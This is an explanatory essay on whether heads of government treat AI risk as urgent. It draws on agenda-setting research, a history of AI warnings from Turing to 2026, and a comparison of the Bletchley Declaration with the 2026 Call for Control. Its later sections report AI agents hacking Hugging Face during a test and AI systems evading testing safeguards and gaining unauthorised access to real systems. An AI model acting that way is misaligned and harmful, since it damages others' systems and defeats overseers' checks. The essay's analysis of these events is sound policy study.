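# Will world leaders treat AI progress as urgent? The record of public and elite attention to AI risk

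## What urgency means and how an issue reaches a leader

AI risk is the chance of serious, large-scale harm from artificial intelligence. The harm may come from misuse, such as criminals using an AI system to break into a hospital's computers, or from loss of control, where people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system. Writers and scientists have warned about machines escaping human control for more than seventy years, and heads of government have repeated the warning since 2023.

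It is less clear that those leaders treat the matter as urgent. In September 2026, twenty-two political leaders, most of them presidents or prime ministers, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. That same month, 31% of Americans named an economic problem as the country's main one in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* poll. In late October, AI was not among voters' top three issues, which were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

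These facts have several possible explanations. The leaders may be more concerned about AI than their voters are. Signing may have required nothing of them. Or Americans may worry a good deal about AI and still put the economy first. Telling these explanations apart requires precise terms.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which systems count changes over time. The September call does not define "frontier AI" or "control". Existential risk is much narrower than AI risk and means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A minister who warns about AI and cyberattacks is therefore not yet warning about extinction. Loss of control could lead to an existential catastrophe but need not, since engineers might lose control of a system for a day and then regain it.

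Concern about an issue is also different from its salience. Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks them directly about the issue. Salience is how important the issue is to them compared with other issues. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported a measure of concern: in September 2026, 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Gallup (2026) measured salience in July by asking an open-ended question, with no list of answers to choose from: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" A worker who fears for her job can honestly answer "inflation" if she thinks it is the bigger problem for the country.

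*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) cautioned that in answers to such questions, the economy and foreign affairs can crowd out smaller issues that people do care about. In Gallup's monthly readings since August 2022, between 24% and 46% of respondents have named an economic problem, which leaves limited room for everything else. If hardly anyone names technology, its salience is probably low, but people may still worry about it.

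Salience describes the public, and the equivalent term for a government is its agenda, the short list of issues it is seriously working on at a given time. An issue may get onto the agenda because voters demand it or because elites do. Elites are people whose position gives them unusual influence on policy, such as heads of government, legislators, senior officials, company heads and leading scientists.

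### Four signs of urgency

Observers can only infer a leader's sense of urgency from what the leader does. Four kinds of conduct are useful evidence: speaking about the issue, spending their own time on it, committing money and staff to it, and accepting binding rules that require giving something up.

Speech is the weakest of these, mainly because a leader who felt no urgency would often say the same things. Few voters want machines to escape human control, so a leader who promises to prevent it offends almost no one. The promise takes a few minutes to make, doesn't limit what else the leader can promise, and isn't legally binding. Speech is still some evidence, since a leader who never mentions a subject in public has probably not made it a priority, though this inference is less reliable when the work is secret.

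A leader's own time is scarcer. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) starts from the fact that officials receive far more information than they can act on, which makes deciding what to attend to a central problem of government. An hour spent with AI scientists can't be spent on a war or a budget. But outsiders see only the published part of a leader's diary, and a meeting with the head of an AI company may well be about where to build a data centre.

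Money and staff leave a better record. Peters and Hogwood measured political attention by looking at government organisations because these are "real", in that laws establish them and they have staff and budgets. They thought budgets alone were a poor measure because spending can rise without any decision, for instance when more people qualify for a benefit. They also conceded that governments sometimes move an office to another department without changing its work, and that an organisation's work can change without a reorganisation. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, changed its approach to the environment considerably with hardly any change in its structure. A new AI institute is therefore stronger evidence of attention if it has new staff and new powers than if it is an old unit with a new name.

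Binding rules are the strongest sign of urgency when they force a company to delay a product or a state to give up a commercial or military advantage, and the leader has to face whoever is angry about it. A law that orders companies to do what they already do would also be binding, but it would be little evidence of urgency.

All four signs can appear when a leader sees AI as urgent but not its risks. A president may give speeches on AI, meet its developers every month and spend billions on it, all in the hope of growth or military strength. The signs are evidence of urgency about AI risk only where the time, money or law is directed at preventing harm.

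### From the news to the public

Most people have no direct experience of a frontier AI laboratory, or of most other things that governments deal with, so they rely on the news. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), by the journalism professors McCombs and Shaw, is the standard account of the consequences. It takes up an idea of the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had written that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

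Their study took place in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. Between 18 September and 6 October they interviewed 100 voters who had not yet firmly decided how to vote, drawn at random from the registers of five precincts. Each voter named the two or three main things they thought the government should do something about, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over nearly the same weeks the researchers collected political news from the nine sources that supplied almost all of it locally: five newspapers, two news magazines and two television networks' evening broadcasts. They sorted both the answers and the news into 15 categories, and divided the news into major items (such as a lead story or at least 45 seconds of television) and minor ones.

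The two lists matched almost exactly. The correlation between voters' emphasis and the media's was .967 for major items and .979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw then checked a rival explanation, that people notice mainly the news about their own side. Among voters who leaned towards a candidate, voters' emphasis matched all the news more closely than news about their own party in 18 of 24 comparisons.

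The coefficients are less decisive than they look. The tables list only five named issues, from foreign policy to civil rights, which is few for a correlation. The study compares a group of voters with a group of news outlets in one town at one time. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlations did not prove their hypothesis. Voters and editors might both have been reacting to the same events, or editors might have been giving readers what they wanted. McCombs and Shaw thought the first explanation unlikely because voters had hardly any other way to follow national politics, and the second unlikely because other studies had found that journalists and audiences differ about what is newsworthy. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is a measurement. Researchers have since studied the question for decades in many countries. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*,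 describe how the field widened from which issues people think about to include which features of an issue they think about.

If McCombs and Shaw are right, the share of people who name AI in open-ended polls should rise after news coverage of AI risk rises, and fall after it falls. Years of heavy coverage without a change in those answers would be evidence against them. The coverage has to be about the risks, however. Of the 558 major campaign items in the 1968 study, 28% analysed the campaign itself (who was ahead and why) and only 10% dealt with foreign policy, even though it was during the Vietnam War. News about AI can likewise be mostly about share prices and product launches. Later research suggests that stories about lost jobs might well lead readers to think of AI as a jobs issue, without thinking about loss of control.

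### Why attention fades

Anthony Downs, an American economist, looked at how public attention changes over years rather than the few weeks McCombs and Shaw studied. He was responding to a surge of American interest in the environment, which had grown much faster than the environment itself had changed. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that public attention to most domestic problems follows a five-stage "issue-attention cycle".

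1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow, often after dramatic events. People are frightened and at the same time confident that society can solve the problem fairly soon.
3. People gradually realise the cost of significant progress. A solution would take a lot of money and would also require sacrifices, because the arrangements that cause the problem benefit many people.
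4. Intense public interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, others are bored, and by then a newer issue is usually in its own stage of alarm.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue sits in limbo, with occasional returns of interest. Institutions and programmes from the period of alarm usually survive.

Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and to have no lasting power to excite. AI risk fits this description only partly. The benefits of AI are widespread, and a government that slowed it down would be taking something away from users and investors. But the worst harms would fall on everyone rather than a minority, and they lie in the future. AI may also stay exciting for longer than traffic or poverty did. The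 difference in timing seems more important. Downs thought that conditions are usually "far worse during the pre-problem stage" than by the time the public takes an interest, but AI systems keep getting more capable after the alarm, so new incidents could restart the cycle.

If AI follows Downs's cycle, alarm will rise quickly, then decline as people see what they would have to give up to restrain AI, well before anyone has solved the problem. If attention kept rising for years while voters and leaders could see those sacrifices, that would be evidence against Downs. A short dip would not be evidence either way. He gave no lengths for the stages, so an observer can identify a peak only in hindsight.

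The main objection to Downs is that some issues never really fade, because institutions outlive the attention that created them. An agency has staff who publish figures, clients who would miss it and a budget that legislators must debate. Peters and Hogwood tested this by counting each time the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation between 1933 and 1982, a total of 2,071 events. They did find cycles, with a clear peak decade in almost every policy area. But in the five areas where they could compare activity before and after a peak, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. Many of the later events were replacements of earlier bodies, so officials were still reworking what the first wave of interest had produced.

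Downs anticipated part of this when he wrote that problems which have been through the cycle almost always get more attention and effort than problems the public has yet to discover. The disagreement is about how much that remaining attention and effort matters. Downs's own test case was the environment. By the time of a later article in Resources, it had gone from an issue of limited concern to one of universal concern, with large majorities across all social groups committed to protecting it. This seriously challenges the idea that people stop caring at the end of the cycle, but it is less of a problem for Downs's claim, which was about the centre of public attention. A person can be committed to clean water for decades without ever naming it as the country's main problem. The 2018 blog post *Issue-attention cycle*, which reprints the first part of Downs's essay, similarly observes that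 in answers to Gallup's question, economic conditions are a constant worry while other issues come and go.

The institutions that governments create while people are alarmed about AI therefore matter a great deal. An institute with a legal mandate could keep AI on the agenda through years of little public interest.

### From attention to a decision

Public attention is useful to a campaigner only if governments respond to it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Peters and Hogwood compared their peaks with answers to Gallup's "most important problem" question from 79 polls between 1935 and 1981. In seven of twelve policy areas, public salience and organisational activity peaked in the same decade. In four more, government activity peaked in the decade after public salience did. With five decades, chance alone would have produced perhaps two or three same-decade matches, so the two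 are probably related. But a decade is a very coarse unit, and Peters and Hogwood called their findings tentative.

In contrast, a study described at Good Authority, a political science website, found that significant change in US domestic policy was no more likely on an issue when the public considered it the country's most important problem. The study identified these changes from 268 scholarly histories of policy since 1945. Most were laws, and the rest were executive orders, agency rules and court decisions. Sustained coverage and public concern usually did not change how insiders built coalitions.

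The two studies count different things, which may explain why their findings conflict. Creating or rearranging an office is easier than passing a major law. If that is the reason, public alarm about AI should produce institutes and task forces more readily than major laws, and insiders could still get rules they want even when public attention is low.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon drew on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy to explain how insiders get an issue onto the government's agenda. He thought that three separate "streams" run side by side, rather than the textbook sequence in which officials notice a problem, compare solutions and choose one. In the problem stream, a crisis or a worrying statistic draws officials' attention to a condition. In the policy stream, specialists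 draft and revise proposals, often for years and often before anyone has a problem to attach them to. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, the national mood and pressure from organised interests. A major change becomes likely when the three meet in a "window", when attention is high, a workable proposal is ready, and people in power have both the motive and the opportunity to adopt it. The proposal has to exist beforehand because windows are short, and attention may shift before anybody has acted. Kingdon called the people who keep a proposal ready and push for it when a window opens "policy entrepreneurs".

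On Kingdon's account, a warning shot, meaning an AI incident alarming enough to change minds but short of catastrophe, would by itself produce speeches and perhaps an inquiry. Binding rules would follow only if someone had already drafted them and the government stood to gain, or at least not to lose much, by passing them. The rules would probably resemble the existing draft, even if it suited the incident badly. If a government wrote a costly law from scratch after an incident, against the wishes of its own coalition, that would be hard to reconcile with his account.

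His account is also easy to fit to any outcome in hindsight. A historian can find a problem, a proposal and a political motive behind any law that passed, and can find one of them missing when a law failed. To test the account fairly on AI, somebody would have to write down, before the next incident, which proposals are ready and which governments have a reason to adopt them.

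## Public warnings by scientists, company heads and other prominent figures

For half a century, the people who warned about intelligent machines mostly had no proposal that a government could adopt, and few of them were addressing governments. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave one of the first warnings in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He predicted that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", but he did not suggest any response. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces the idea of a rapid machine takeover to this talk.

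In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), first given as a lecture to a scientists' committee on human welfare, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explained how people might lose control of machines. His main example was a checkers program that learned from earlier games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours. People could in principle work out how such a machine reached its decisions, but a fast machine might finish its task before they understood what it was doing. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner with unsold stock. A machine that learned to fight a push-button war would have to practise on war games, because fighting enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring of those games left out something people cared about, the machine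 might win by that scoring at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener asked his fellow scientists to be quite sure that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really wanted, and to stop assuming that faster progress is always better.

The statistician I. J. Good was at least as much an enthusiast as a critic. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. This is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with less and less human work. Good's one condition was that the first machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist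 and novelist, quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and complained that Good had not followed the argument through. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Bill Joy (2000), chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment" in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*. He meant giving up the most dangerous lines of research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which he discussed together because all three might produce things that copy themselves. His model was the unilateral and unconditional US decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that checking compliance would be much harder this time, because governments had run the weapons programmes, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit and would resist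 inspectors who wanted to see their secrets. Joy also wanted scientists to take something like a Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary. When he raised all this with people who knew the field, some told him that it was "nothing new".

### From remarks to open letters, 2014 to 2018

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and two professors, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, warned that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, quotes the passage in *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025).

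Three of the best-known warnings of the following months came in answer to questions. On 24 October 2014 an audience member at MIT asked Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, about AI. Musk guessed that it was "our biggest existential threat" and compared it to "summoning the demon", according to the Washington Examiner's *Space entrepreneur thinks artificial intelligence is 'summoning the demon'* (2014). In December, when asked about new software for his speech system, Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", according to its report *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He added that humans "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". Imperial College London reprinted that passage with a reply from Murray Shanahan, one of its AI researchers. On 28 January 2015 (the date given in Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're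 not worried about super intelligent AI*, 2015), a Reddit user asked Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder, how great a threat superintelligence would be. Gates replied that he agreed with Musk and could not understand "why some people are not concerned". Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* gives his full answer.

Only Musk suggested that governments act. He was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be some oversight, perhaps at the national and international level, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014).

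The first large open letter was milder still. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, issued it in January 2015 after a conference in Puerto Rico. Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015) called research on making AI "robust and beneficial" both "important and timely" in *Letter to the Editor*, the version printed in *AI Magazine*. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. They included all three founders of Google-owned DeepMind, a research director at Microsoft, and Shanahan. The total later passed 1,000. The trade magazine CIO, in *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, described the letter as being about AI "developing beyond human control",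 which is much more alarming than the wording people had signed.

The signatories soon got some of what they wanted. On 15 January, Musk announced $10 million for research grants, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. It helped that a single donor could supply what they were asking for.

In a 2018 essay in *The Atlantic*, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger worried that people would come to depend on machines whose decisions nobody could explain. He proposed that the US government create a presidential commission to work out a national approach. He was writing about what AI might do to human reasoning and politics, not about extinction.

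### The two texts of 2023

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, FLI published a letter that called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. It gave some of its reasons as questions, including "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The signers included Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind current AI.

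Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, did not sign. At the start of May he left Google after a decade there, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He also no longer thought that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to a collection of dated quotations by the campaign group ControlAI. At 75 he gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have, but few of the others who had warned about AI had given up anything.

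Later that month, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that the world should make it a "global priority" to reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction, as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Gates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the three leading AI companies.

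Commentators often conflate the two texts. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a critical review of academic papers on existential risk from AI, give a single list of notable signatories for both that includes Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk signed only the letter, and Altman signed only the sentence. The difference matters because the letter contained a demand with a deadline, which would have held back OpenAI in particular, since it had built GPT-4 and was the company best placed to go beyond it. The sentence described a worse outcome than the letter did but committed nobody to any action. "Global priority" could mean a treaty or a research grant, so even a government that fully agreed would not have known what to do next.

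### Warnings since 2025

In October 2025, FLI issued a new statement that went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all mental work) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did people from outside the field, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did not sign it.

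Pope Leo XIV made AI an early theme of his papacy. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. This is a warning about AI risk in the broad sense, and a Catholic head of government could take it entirely seriously and conclude that the priority was to protect jobs.

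The warnings of September 2026 followed an incident that summer in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test OpenAI was running. On 21 September the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to a summary in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, was using the warning to argue for much tougher rules, so he had a reason to pick out the panel's strongest word.

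Two days later, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting that France had convened. The speakers included the heads of both the company whose test had gone wrong and the company it had damaged. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman told the council, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei said that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Both praised the technology's benefits, but asked governments to set safeguards before it became too powerful to restrain and to make sure that no single company or country ended up with all of its power.

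Amodei was more specific, and wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for handling misuse and loss of control. Aguirre summarises the three men's joint message as a call for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. None of these measures would require a company to stop training a model, although a strict enough testing standard might delay one. In the same session, the US delegation rejected new global governance.

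### What changed between 1951 and 2026

Forecasts have placed the dangers closer over time. In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century, then 35 years away. Vinge in 1993 and Joy in 2000 each expected the technology to be possible in about thirty years. In March 2025 Musk told Senator Ted Cruz that there was a 10% to 20% chance of killer robots annihilating humanity, and put it five to ten years away.

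Good's date passed without such a machine, so an official who knows that has some reason to discount the next prediction. But the predicted interval has shrunk from thirty years to a few, and it presumably would have stayed at thirty if people were only repeating an old false alarm. Hinton publicly shortened his own estimate after decades of work in the field. The forecasts differ in subject, since Musk was talking about a catastrophe and the earlier writers about when a machine could exist. Even so, a head of government who believes the current forecasts cannot leave the matter to a successor, as one could in 1965.

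The people giving the warnings have also changed. Turing, Wiener and Good were academics describing machines that nobody could yet build. By 2026, the heads of companies building them were warning the UN Security Council. They could point to specific harms, such as biological weapons and a break-in that had already happened, whereas Turing could only speak of machines taking control.

The change in demands is clearest in FLI's record. FLI called for research in its 2015 letter, a six-month pause in 2023, and a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. After the UN meetings of September 2026, Aguirre called on every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets, and halt work on recursive self-improvement. Over the same period, the company heads moved much less, from a sentence that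 contained no request to a call for common testing standards, which is a real proposal but far smaller than FLI's.

### Do company heads gain from the warnings?

Joy thought in 2000 that "there is no profit in publicizing the dangers." Many critics now believe that there is, because talk of extinction implies that a company's product is extremely powerful, which may impress investors and customers. Such talk may also draw attention away from harms that AI is already doing.

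Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, makes the second charge at length. His *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) compares AI executives with the tobacco companies that met in 1953 and decided to call for more research whenever evidence of harm appeared. He argues that the AI industry has found a better method, which is to talk about enormous future harms. In early 2023, before the pause letter and the extinction warning appeared, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril also points out that none of the executives who signed the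 pause letter paused. He does not think the executives plotted this together, and finds it more likely that they noticed the story worked and kept telling it.

The speech is good evidence that the warning reached a leader and was compatible with treating the companies leniently. It is weaker evidence about the signatories' motives, because von der Leyen would have heard the same words from sincere signatories. The new subject also did not completely replace the old one, since the European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024.

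The theory that talk of extinction is advertising for AI fits the record poorly. If it were true, the companies with the most AI to sell should have talked about extinction the most, but most of them played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

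Several company heads also warned about AI before they had much to advertise. ControlAI's collection includes a warning from Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, in 2011, and one from Amodei in 2017, years before Anthropic existed. ControlAI is a campaign group and chose these quotations because they are alarming, so they cannot show how often either man talked this way. But warnings this early are hard to explain as part of a strategy that began in 2023.

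Altman's record is more awkward for both sides. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A few months later, when he was helping to found OpenAI, he predicted that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. He became more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In late 2023 he said that he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* does not mention the possibility. In October 2025, when an interviewer asked whether he still thought superintelligence was the greatest threat to mankind's existence, he answered "Yes". If he had been using fear to sell a product, he would be unlikely to have dropped it just as sales took off. But his changing statements also make him a poor guide to how worried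 a government should be.

The companies' lobbying counts against a further version of the charge, that they were frightening politicians into passing regulation that only large firms could afford to comply with. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety helped to draft a Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for the most powerful models and made their developers legally liable. OpenAI opposed it, a year after its chief executive had signed the center's statement about extinction. Google and Meta opposed it too, and the governor vetoed it. Their opposition is consistent with Kayser-Bril's view that the companies would rather talk about distant dangers than face rules now. It is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that executives can fear what they are building and still not want to pay for precautions.

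Many of the people who have warned about AI do not sell it. Wiener and Hawking had no AI company to promote, and Bengio and Russell have spent their careers mainly in universities. Academics can gain attention and research money from an alarming subject, but that is equally true of scientists who study earthquakes or epidemics.

Arguments about money can also be made against the sceptics. Brookings argued in July 2025 that policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent AI risks than extinction, and it disclosed that Meta, whose chief executive had dismissed such fears, was one of its donors. It said that donors had not influenced the findings, which may well be true. The article's more serious weakness is that its case for waiting relied on a claim that soon became outdated, that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well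 as an ordinary human technician.

Bareis and colleagues offer a better kind of criticism because they address the arguments themselves. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, vague definitions of AI that relied on consciousness or self-awareness, and little interest in who owns and runs the systems. Their search ended in September 2024 and excluded blogs, books and commentaries, where, as they note, much of this debate takes place. The review is therefore a fair criticism of the academic literature up to that date, but a less reliable guide to the strongest arguments for worry.

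### What a list of signatories can show

The 2023 statement had enough famous signatories to refute the claim that only cranks worry about AI, and it gave politicians respectable people to cite. But a list of signatures cannot show how common the worry is among experts, because nobody counts those who declined to sign or never heard of the letter. Measuring that takes a survey with a known sample, like the one of 475 AI researchers that their professional association reported in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Fame is also a poor measure of expertise. Hawking's opinion carried weight because of his physics, and Prince Harry's signature is not evidence of how hard AI systems are to control.

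The open letters are less independent of one another than they look, because three of them came mostly from one network. FLI organised the letters of 2015, March 2023 and October 2025, and many people signed more than one. Musk signed the first two and also paid for the research that followed the first.

Signatures are most informative when signing requires some sacrifice. The heads of the three leading companies all signed the one-sentence warning, which required nothing of them, but not the calls for a pause or a prohibition. They may have thought a pause unworkable, or feared that a less careful rival would overtake them, so their refusal doesn't prove that the warning was insincere. But it does mean that a government can't take their signatures on the warning as consent to rules that would slow them down.

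## What heads of government have said and signed

Presidents and prime ministers began discussing AI risk much later than scientists did, and at first only in passing. Barack Obama told *Wired* in October 2016 that an algorithm whose only job was to get the nuclear codes and launch missiles would be a problem if it taught itself and was good at the job. But he had told his national security team not to worry much yet about machines taking over the world, and to worry more about hostile groups breaking into computer systems. He thought somebody should be standing near the power cord in case a machine did start to get out of hand.

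Vladimir Putin told Russian pupils on 1 September 2017 that AI brought threats that were hard to predict, and that whoever led in it would "become the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it knew. His concern was mainly which country would control AI, and he seems to have assumed that somebody could control it.

On 24 September 2019 Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots caring for old people or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". The joke made the news. In the same speech, Johnson said he wanted countries to agree on principles for new technologies and invited other leaders to a summit in London to discuss them. Neither Obama nor Putin had asked other governments for anything as specific.

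### How extinction entered official speeches

On 30 March 2023, shortly after the pause letter appeared, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about an AI researcher's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die". People in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre joked about the reporter's delivery and then pointed to the administration's existing work on AI. The laughter shows how odd the question sounded in that room two months before the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement. It is poor evidence of what President Biden thought, because it came mostly from journalists.

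In a speech to the European Parliament on 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and proposed a global panel on AI, modelled on the one that reviews climate science for governments. Such a panel would inform governments but not bind them.

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, read out the whole extinction statement on 26 October 2023, in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He then said this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". He said he did not want to be alarmist and that some experts thought it would never happen. He listed loss of control after biological weapons, terrorism and cybercrime, among "the most unlikely but extreme cases".

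These remarks are consistent, since a person can think a house fire unlikely and still buy insurance. But a leader who thinks this way will take only modest precautions, as Sunak did. He put off regulation and set up an institute to study the most capable models.

### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and also mentioned "unintended issues of control". They promised to identify risks together, develop their own policies, support a network of researchers and meet again.

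Quartz reported that binding regulation was not a goal of the summit, because Sunak wanted to understand AI before regulating it. In a speech at the American embassy in London that week, US Vice-President Kamala Harris called for immediate action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks, of which existential threats were only one part. So the two governments that did most to put frontier AI on the diplomatic agenda already disagreed about which risks to address first.

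Elon Musk, a guest at the summit, made fun of it as Sunak began his closing remarks. According to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*, he shared a cartoon in which figures representing Britain, the EU, the US and China declare AI a potentially catastrophic risk "and I cannot wait to develop it first". Musk had himself founded an AI company that year. The cartoon is a fair description of the incentives, although a government can sincerely fear a technology and therefore want it before its rivals have it.

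The next summit was in Seoul, where on 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that gave innovation and inclusion the same weight as safety. China did not sign it. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed a more important document. They promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. On paper this is the most demanding promise from any of the summits, since keeping it could mean abandoning a product. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

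France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It dealt mostly with access, jobs, energy use and market concentration, and included little on catastrophic harm. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

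Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris statement, but their reasons differed. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with the harder questions of national security. Britain's official objection was therefore that the statement was too weak on some of the dangers, while Vance thought there was already too much talk of danger.

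The declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, in February 2026, received the most endorsements, from 86 countries including the United States, China and Britain. They called for secure and trustworthy AI and drew attention to several voluntary initiatives. At the same summit Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States could still endorse the declaration because the declaration did not set up any global governance.

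### The September 2026 call

Seven months later, on 21 September 2026, a smaller group of leaders asked for more in their *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published as the UN General Assembly met in New York. The first three names were Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and its prime minister, Petteri Orpo. According to the text on the Finnish president's website, the signatories had seen AI systems get around testing safeguards and gain unauthorised access to real-world systems. They added that scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

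The Bletchley Declaration is the natural comparison, as both texts are about the most capable models.

| | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Call for Control, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, and the president of the European Commission |
| Danger | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", through misuse or problems of control | "Serious risks to safety and security", with examples that had already happened |
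| Testing | A strong responsibility on developers to make systems safe, including by testing | "Mandatory" testing before release |
| Outside checks | Encouragement to be open about plans for managing risk | Independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks |
| Incidents | No provision | Shared reporting of serious safety incidents |
| International machinery | A network of researchers | "Explore creating" a body to set standards, enable verification and convene states |
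| Legal force | None | None |

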